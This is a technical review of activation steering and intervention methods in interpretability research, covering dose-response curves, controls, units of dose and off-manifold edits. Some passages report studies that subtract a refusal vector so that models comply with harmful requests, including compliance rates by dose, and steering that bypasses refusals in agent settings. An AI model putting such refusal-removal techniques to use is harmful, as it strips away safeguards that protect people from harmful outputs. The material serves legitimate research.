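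Their experiments support the general point but not an exact equivalence. They steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular vectors to v. This typically changed the trait scores by 0.12–0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores, even for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. However, these comparisons are between two steered runs, so the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

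However, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 54–105% as much as v itself had, so the model did not ignore these vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same norm, with a ratio of 0.67–0.73 in Qwen. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with one is an edit √2 times as large. We would therefore expect a ratio of 0.71 if the model responded equally to all directions.

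They also estimate that 86–94% of the activation space has no effect on the output. They base this estimate on how activations vary over 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 199 directions of variation in any model. Guo and colleagues proved that natural variation doesn't determine how a network responds in other directions.

Directions that only partly resemble the original, like those in the sycophancy experiment, provide better evidence that many vectors work. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that vectors from different methods acted through interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. They could also set 85–96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect.

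Edits in different places can have similar effects, just as edits in different directions can. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that when researchers optimised edits to make a model more truthful, editing 16 randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as editing the heads that supposedly represent truthfulness. A simpler method had worked better on the supposed truthfulness heads than on random ones, but this difference disappeared once the researchers used the best edit for each set.

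### A small edit along a probe's direction

Steering with a large vector succeeds easily, but the success is hard to interpret. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) instead adds a vector of length 1 along the direction that a probe uses to read a variable. Xun defends this as a conservative test because it is the most direct push along a direction known to carry the information. If it fails, anyone claiming control has to explain why a less direct edit would succeed. The edit is also the same in every model, which makes models easier to compare than if each vector were tuned separately.

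Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints during training. From the first checkpoint on, probes ranked pairs of opposite cases correctly at least 99% of the time. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions, and trying other coefficients did not change this. Adding the probe's direction pushed the answer the wrong way in four combinations, all early in training, and helped in one. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

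Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it becomes causal. The results give good reason not to assume that an accurate probe's direction will steer the model. They are weaker evidence that the models ignore the information, because later layers may read it along a different direction. Kumar and colleagues showed how a probe can combine the target feature with correlated ones.

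The test also had limited resolution. The largest effect in any combination was 0.016, while random directions typically had effects of 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. The relative size of an edit of length 1 also changed during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical component of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the same edit was 26 times the natural component at the start and less than half of it at the end.

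Xun also divides each effect by this natural component. The ratio is at most about 0.11% in the fully trained models, which Xun interprets as a sign that later layers are increasingly insensitive to the direction. But the effect is a change in logits and the component is a length in activation space, and the ratio falls as the component grows even if the effect stays the same.

The hidden-bit experiment shows that a small addition can work when the direction and place are right. A small addition that succeeds is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but a failure could have several explanations.

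### Controls for a steering claim

The necessary controls depend on how much the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | What to test |
|---|---|
| The vector controls the behaviour | New prompts, with the layer and coefficient fixed beforehand |
| The direction matters, not just the size | The opposite vector, vectors for other concepts, and random vectors matched on norm and on KL divergence |
| The vector carries the concept | Prompts that separate the concept from answer letters, disagreement with the user and similar confounds |
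| The model uses this direction by itself | The vector at natural size, and the model's own activation at the same place |
| The edit changes a state the model computes from | A later operation whose correct result depends on the edited value |

Raj selected layers and coefficients on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average effect was nearly the same on both (0.125 and 0.124). But steering that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always work on written responses. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

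A vector can also change more than its target. Raj accepted only coefficients that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three general benchmarks. The same edits lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on school mathematics, which was not among the three, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

As a separate control for negative results, Luo and colleagues recommend adding directions with a known cosine similarity to a vector that works, and finding the lowest similarity at which the test still detects an effect. If the test misses even directions that closely resemble the working vector, its failure to detect an effect from a new vector is weak evidence that the new vector has none.

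## How effects change with the size of the edit

Every steering result depends on a coefficient the researcher chose. To produce a dose-response curve, researchers repeat the edit at many sizes and plot the effect against size. The curve is usually an average over many prompts, unlike the idealised response curve for one input, and the larger edits may change much more than the chosen feature.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for refusal. They built a refusal vector for the language model Tülu-3-8B from seven pooled safety datasets, scaled it to length 1, and subtracted multiples of it while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Another model judged whether each response began to comply.

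| Dose | Begins to comply | Gets stuck in repetition | Begins to comply, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | – | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| 4 | 38% | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 79% | 0% | 4% |
| 8 | 91% | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% | 5% |
| 12 | 26% | 100% | 5% |

The effect is small up to a threshold near dose 2, rises steeply until 6, reaches a ceiling around 8 and then falls. Testing a single dose would give only one of these rows, and a researcher who tried only doses 4 and 12 might conclude that the vector is weak and that the dose matters little. The peak of 91% is partly misleading, because a response can begin to comply and then repeat itself. The largest effect in the table without this repetition is 79%.

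The threshold differs between prompts. When Bodin and colleagues added the same vector to make the model refuse harmless requests, the smallest dose that worked had a median of 1 on one set of requests that resemble harmful ones, 3 on another such set, and 5 on ordinary instructions. Even if the model's response to each prompt flipped abruptly, the average over prompts would rise gradually because the flips would happen at different doses. The steepness of an average curve is therefore weak evidence of how sharply the model responds to any one prompt.

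### Why single words peak before the concept does

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of these curves in a simplified model. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The model stores one vector per context and turns it into logits with a single matrix, without further layers or normalisation. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

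The steering vector is again a difference of means. For each token, let M be its average log-probability in the contexts that have the target concept minus its average log-probability in those that don't. Steering with coefficient α then gives

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(αM)

Suppose the target concept is joy and the model has only three possible next tokens.

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "glad" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 4) | Both joy words |
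|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 99.9% |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M weighted by the current probabilities. Steering raises that average, which starts at 0.22 here and passes 2 when α is about 1.1. From then on, "glad" loses probability to "ecstatic". Most tokens rise and then fall in this way, but those with the highest M always rise and those with the lowest M always fall. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M than those inside it, so they peak earlier.

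The total probability p of the concept's tokens keeps rising with α, along an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope is p(1 − p) times the gap in average M between the concept's tokens and the others. Because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, the curve is nearly flat at both ends. A prompt on which joy words start at 0.1% needs a larger α to reach the steep part than one on which they start at 10%.

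The choice of output measure can therefore reverse the conclusion. At α = 3, a researcher who tracked only the word "glad" would find that the vector suppresses it, even though joy words make up nearly all of the output.

Steering also has a cost. For small α, the model's average loss on its training data rises by

½·α²·V

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model can't improve in either direction. Doubling a small dose therefore roughly doubles the change in the concept's probability but quadruples the cost.

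### Large coefficients and tests on real models

In real transformers, normalisation after a large edit shrinks the rest of the residual stream. If the activation is (3, 4) and the vector is (1, 0), adding 100 times the vector gives (1.00, 0.04) after scaling to length 1. Later blocks can't restore the original proportions, because normalising each block's input limits the size of its output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows, the logits approach those the model would compute from the normalised steering vector alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the loss levels off instead of continuing to rise with α². An experiment in this range shows which tokens the vector itself promotes, but not how the model uses the feature on a particular prompt.

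They tested the predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large coefficients. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted, but the plots follow only the eight most likely tokens at a coefficient of 200, so they can't show how common the pattern is across the vocabulary. The tokens that became most likely at large coefficients were the ones with the most extreme M at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. The evidence therefore supports the predicted shape of the curves better than the explanation of which tokens become most likely.

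Most of the curves for whole concepts were S-shaped. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts at each edit size, and a judge model labelled whether the concept was present. The curves were less clean for harder concepts such as lying and for edits in early layers, and some dipped before rising again. In one case, a small edit towards evil made Gemma 3 1B write words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge labelled as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of this early rise, so the dip that followed it was largely due to how the completions were labelled.

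Sampling can also create an apparent threshold. A concept's probability can rise a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, without the concept appearing in any of 384 completions at either edit size.

### When trait expression peaks and falls

Other studies find an inverted-U curve instead of an S-curve. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The average score for expressing the trait rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily and approached zero at large coefficients.

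The two results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. The judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments accepted any word related to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge scored how well a response exhibited the trait, and an incoherent response is unlikely to exhibit it well. The same edit could therefore give an S-shaped curve under the first measure and an inverted U under the second.

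The best coefficient depended on the behaviour and on the data used to build the vector. A minority of traits, mostly formatting traits, benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. The ranking of behaviours also depended on the analysis. Personas such as pirates peaked higher than personality traits in the coefficient sweep, but in a comparison with prompting, steered responses scored 67.1 out of 100 on personas and 90.8 on personality traits.

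*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) steered Gemma-2-2B towards chosen topics and scored the topic and the coherence of the text separately. With the same method, the topic score for London kept rising to more than 0.9 as steering strength increased, while the score for weddings peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. At very high strengths, the London vector produced almost nothing but fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, a loss of variety that a topic score alone would not show.

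A reversal also appears in a much larger model. In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results at a range of injection strengths on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The best strength varied between concepts, but strengths of 2 and 4 succeeded most often. At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's output, and the model did not report noticing an injection. A researcher who tested only high strengths would therefore find little sign of detection.

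The highest response on a curve depends on both the vector and the prompt, so a low peak doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives. The paper also cites work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

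*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on a Qwen model at strengths of 3.5–6 and a Llama model at strengths of 3–11. In both models, coherence declined as strength increased. Detection appeared at lower strengths in Qwen, but this doesn't show that Qwen is more sensitive, because each strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model.

### Slopes and inputs that move the wrong way

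Researchers often reduce a curve to one number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a steerability score, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Because the doses are symmetric around zero, the slope is

S = [0.5·D(0.5) + 1·D(1) + 1.5·D(1.5)] / 7

where D(λ) is the average logit difference at dose λ minus the one at −λ.

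Any effect that is the same for both signs of the edit cancels out of the slope. This is useful when disruption shifts the output in the same direction for both signs, but it also hides asymmetry. Suppose one vector raises the logit difference by 2 per unit at positive doses and does nothing at negative doses, while another changes it by 1 per unit in both directions. Both have a slope of 1. Plotting positive and negative doses separately would show that the first vector can add the behaviour but not reduce it.

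The slope also hides differences between inputs. If a dose of 1 raises the logit difference by 3 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other 30%, the average effect is 1.5, the same as for a vector that raises it by 1.5 on every input. The thesis therefore counts the inputs whose logit difference moves the wrong way, which it calls anti-steerable.

It tests 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Slopes were steeper and fewer inputs moved the wrong way when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. The same was true when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the vector, measured as the distance between the two groups divided by their spread. Bas and Novak did not divide the distance by the spread, which may be why it did not predict success in their study.

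### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is higher when a smaller dose is enough, from its efficacy, the greatest effect it can have. The same distinction applies to steering. Suppose the effects of two features at dose α are

feature A: 4α / (2 + α)

feature B: 12α / (18 + α)

A has a maximum of 4 and reaches half of it at dose 2, while B has a maximum of 12 and reaches half of it at dose 18.

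| Dose | Effect of A | Effect of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 54 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 0.43 |

A researcher who tested both features at dose 2 would conclude that A is more important, one who used dose 6 would find no difference, and one who used dose 18 would conclude that B is more important. All three measurements are correct. A comparison based on gradients would rank A higher because A's curve is steeper at zero.

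*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows the same problem in real models. Researchers usually choose a coefficient in ordinary chat and may then deploy the steered model as an agent that works through a task over several turns with tools. Some compare the two settings by dividing the steering effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering.

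Pinto measured whole curves in both settings, for vectors that either induce refusals or bypass them, and fitted the function

effect = start + (end − start) / (1 + (m/α)^k)

Here m is the midpoint, the dose at which the effect is halfway between its start and end values, and k sets the steepness. The last column of the table shows how much the ratio varied with the dose.

| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
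|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |

In all five cases, the agent setting amplified steering at some doses and weakened it at others. Cases with similar ratios could also differ in whether the agent setting raised or lowered the dose needed. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at one dose and 1.04 for inducing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B at another, but Llama needed a 21% larger dose as an agent to reach its midpoint, while Qwen2.5-7B needed a 37% smaller one.

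The settings differed mainly in potency. The fitted end values were within 0.012 of each other, and shifting the curve sideways fitted the data better than stretching it vertically in all five cases. But a sideways shift can't fully explain the difference. If two rising curves had the same start and end values and differed only in their midpoints, the ratio would approach 1 at high doses but never cross it. Pinto's test also rejected a pure shift in three of the five cases.

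The evidence that the dose can shift in both directions is weaker, because only Llama clearly needed a larger dose as an agent. When Pinto left out doses above the range where the readings were reliable, the confidence interval for Llama's shift included zero. The argument against the single ratio doesn't depend on Llama, since the ratio crossed 1 in the other four cases too.

Fitted midpoints can also fail. In a sixth case, where steering was used to induce refusals in OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the measured effect was 0.995 at dose 30 and −0.005 at dose 43. Only 23% of responses were coherent at the first dose and 1% at the second. The fitting procedure treated this collapse as the main trend and put the midpoint at 37.1, more than twice the chat value of 16.7. But the measured curves first crossed the halfway level at a slightly lower dose for the agent than for chat. Pinto excluded this case,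 although it would have been the largest example of an agent needing more steering.

### Units of dose

To say that one vector needs a smaller dose than another, a researcher has to measure both in the same unit.

| Unit | Size of the edit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α times the vector as extracted | Longer vectors make larger edits |
| Distance | α times a vector of length 1 | Activations have different lengths in different models |
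| Fraction of the activation's length | Length of the edit divided by the length of h | Models may be more sensitive to some directions than to others |
| Multiple of the maximum | A multiple of the feature's highest observed strength | The maximum depends on the text searched |
| Equal rise in loss | Whatever size raises the loss by a set amount | A harmless direction gets a very large edit |

Comparing vectors by their raw coefficients is misleading when the vectors differ in length. Suppose two vectors have the same direction, but one has length 2 and the other length 6. If the output changes once the edit reaches length 6, the first vector needs a coefficient of 3 and the second a coefficient of 1. The second looks three times as efficient, even though the two edits are identical.

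Bodin and colleagues found this effect when they converted their doses. When the vectors were scaled to length 1, the dose that flipped the typical prompt varied little between vectors. The corresponding coefficients for the original vectors ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 on harmful requests to Tülu-3-8B, mostly because the lengths of those vectors ranged from 2.8 to 5.9.

Dividing the size of an edit by the model's typical activation length makes models easier to compare, but large differences can remain. Across six cases in five models, the largest of Pinto's chat midpoints was 479 times the smallest. After this division, it was 21.7 times the smallest. Excluding Gemma-3-12B reduced that factor to 2.7, so the scaling seemed to work for the other models but failed for Gemma-3-12B.

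Activation length doesn't explain the shifts between chat and agent settings either. Activations were 9–14% shorter in the agent setting, so the same edit was relatively larger there. If this explained the shifts, every agent would have a smaller midpoint, but Llama's was larger.

In the Claude 3 Sonnet clamping experiments, researchers measured edits in multiples of a feature's maximum activation, which relates the size of the edit to how strongly the feature activates on real text. This unit suits SAE features better than difference-of-means vectors, which don't come with an activation on each token. The maximum tends to grow as researchers search more text, so "5 times the maximum" may mean a larger edit in one study than in another.

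When Chalnev and colleagues measured the side effects of many vectors, they scaled each one until the model's loss rose by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. Like matching on KL divergence, this gives smaller coefficients to vectors that disrupt the model more.

Comparing vectors at equal distance shows how strongly the model responds to steps of the same length, while comparing them at equal loss shows how much of the behaviour each vector produces for the same general damage. A vector could have the larger effect at equal distance but produce less of the behaviour at equal loss, because most of the model's response to it is damage.

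### Random vectors at every dose

The effect of a random vector usually grows with the dose too, so a control at one dose isn't enough to interpret results at other doses. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models against sycophancy with vectors for three critical roles: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. They also subtracted a CAA vector for sycophancy. At each dose, they compared the results with those from ten random vectors of the same length. The table shows the change in the model's preference for the sycophantic answer, as a difference in log-probability.

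| Model and vectors | Coefficient | Change | Random vectors, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, critical roles | +2,000 | −0.52 to −0.71 | −0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B, CAA | −2,000 | −0.88 | −0.22 ± 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 32B, critical roles | +200 | −1.70 to −2.27 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 32B, CAA | −200 | −1.97 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |

The evidence that the effects depend on the direction is stronger in Gemma, although the effects look larger in Qwen. Gemma's role vectors lie 2.5–3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, and Qwen's only 1.0–1.7. In Gemma, the curve for the critical roles had left the random band by a coefficient of 1,000 and was furthest from it at 2,000. Kelkar and colleagues chose each coefficient for how far it moved the result from the random average, mostly using separate questions, so the table compares the vectors at close to their most favourable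 coefficients.

Random vectors reduced sycophancy on average at both positive and negative coefficients, possibly because disrupting the model moves its answers towards chance. Unedited Qwen chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, so a model that guessed at random would appear to improve by 34 percentage points. This high baseline also leaves little room for an increase. If a vector lowers sycophancy at one sign and barely raises it at the other, the ceiling may explain the difference, rather than the feature.

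A control applied at the wrong strength can also make a vector look more effective than it is. On 16 true or false factual claims, Qwen gave the correct fact every time with the Skeptic or Judge vector, but only repeated itself with a random vector. The role vectors had a coefficient of 200, while the random vector had one of 2,000, a default carried over from Gemma, so Kelkar and colleagues don't count it as a matched control.

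## Edits that leave the range of natural activations

Researchers usually edit activations to learn what a model does on ordinary inputs. This assumes that the model could have produced the edited activation by itself, and many edits break that assumption. The function vectors in the section on steering, for example, were far longer than the natural distance between the activations of two prompts. An unnatural activation may produce the expected answer through a computation that the model never runs on ordinary inputs.

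Researchers call the set of activations a model produces on natural inputs its activation manifold, because they think it forms a thin and often curved surface inside a much larger space. An edit that leaves this surface is off-manifold. In the strictest sense, an edit is off-manifold if no prompt produces the resulting activation, and almost all steering meets this definition. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector produces such an activation with probability 1. This is expected, because prompts are sequences of discrete tokens and so produce only separate points in a continuous space. A steered activation can miss all of these points and still lie extremely close to one, so the theorem doesn't show that later layers respond to it abnormally.

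### Why partial swaps leave the manifold

Swapping in a whole activation from another input inserts a vector that the model produces naturally, but swapping only part of a vector may create one that it never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, using a disc as an example.

Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, about 7.07 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between any two natural points is guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. Among convex shapes,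 only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes has this property.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If two points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, a swap between them has about a 9.5% chance of leaving it.

To see what happens in real models, Grant and colleagues measured three common methods:

- adding a difference of means, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, in the same model
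- swapping a learned subspace, in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters

The third method is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that swapping it between inputs changes the model's answer as intended. Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one group must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

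The SAE result is for reconstruction alone, with no feature changed. Keeping the SAE's error term, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, avoids this source of divergence. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence doesn't make a method invalid, because some of it has no effect on later layers.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The simplest harmless case is a change v that the next weight matrix W ignores:

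W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

If the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, adding (3, −3) to them has no effect on that layer, however unnatural the new activation is. An edit can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the edit doesn't change that sign.

Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. Adding (3, −3) doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it does affect a claim about how much the first coordinate contributes to that output.

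Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the edit. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows add this difference to the activations of class B.

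| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both edits as evidence that the network represents the class along this direction.

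As a check, Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the range of class A, counting every mixture of A's activations as natural. The first edited activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the effect disappears. But the second edited activation projects to the same point, although it worked through a unit that class A uses. The network doesn't classify even the midpoint of A's two activations as A. The check can therefore reject an edit that used a normal pathway.

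A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, unit 3 also raises the score of a third class, C. The first edit still gives A when a number v from elsewhere in the network is below 0.75. When v is between 0.75 and 1, the edit gives C, although these values of v never produce C without it. Tests that used only values of v below 0.75 would not reveal this.

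### The dispute over subspace patching

A learned subspace is especially likely to exploit a hidden pathway, because training rewards any direction that changes the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

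Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the corresponding component from the activation for 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but this edit leaves that unit unchanged. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, which the output ignores, and affects the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

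Real MLPs have many dimensions available for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order (whether the recipient's name comes first or second) in the naming task. They searched the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

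| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP activation does not reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction has neither problem, though in its case the part that cannot influence the output is approximated as the part that three name mover heads don't use when deciding where to attend.

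Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the success of such a direction is poor evidence about what the MLP has learned. They recommend searching the residual stream, where a signal from earlier layers can't bypass the edit.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, natural differences between inputs generally extend into directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful description of a representation will often include such directions. They argue that testing a direction by removing its ignored part can reject even the correct answer. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder,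 (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

This 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as swapping the subspace that the remainder spans, which amounts to rescaling the remainder to length 1. The output then changes all the way to 5. But the same happens with the illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In an MLP with 768 outputs, many more directions can matter, and the test did separate the two learned directions there.

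Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. They reproduced the low success rate in the MLP and interpret it as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS flips around 85% of answers in some of their own work. They add that a shift in logits can look large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would halve. In the naming task, though, the average logit difference is about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, and that three such components together would flip the answer.

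The reply is more convincing on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that training could find many directions that return one particular answer, and that these would probably not work for other facts.

The disagreement is partly about what a successful swap should establish. The MLP direction influences the answer, which supports a limited claim about control, but this doesn't show that the model normally sends name order through this MLP, because swapping the MLP's complete natural activation has no such effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the results could also be explained by two signals in the MLP that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely to be common.

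### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

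Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along one direction u and computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. If that highest value is 5 and b is 5.2, the unit is silent on every prompt, but an edit that raises u·x to 6 gives it an activation of 0.8. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half used directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so that an edit could trigger them by overshooting. The other half used directions with little natural variation.

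The pathways came in four kinds. The first three send the signal through new units, one existing neuron, or 64 existing neurons, and are visible in the sense that some unit takes a value outside its natural range. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-activation swaps, differences of means at various strengths, and directions learned with DAS. After each edit, they switched off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer flipped back without the pathways.

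They used these labels to test several methods of detecting such successes. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector scores each success by its distance from natural activations, and two wrong-mechanism successes score 2 and 5 while three genuine ones score 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in only two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

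The table shows results for the gender task. The distance is from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour, and the ranges cover the three visible kinds of pathway.

| Model | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
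| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

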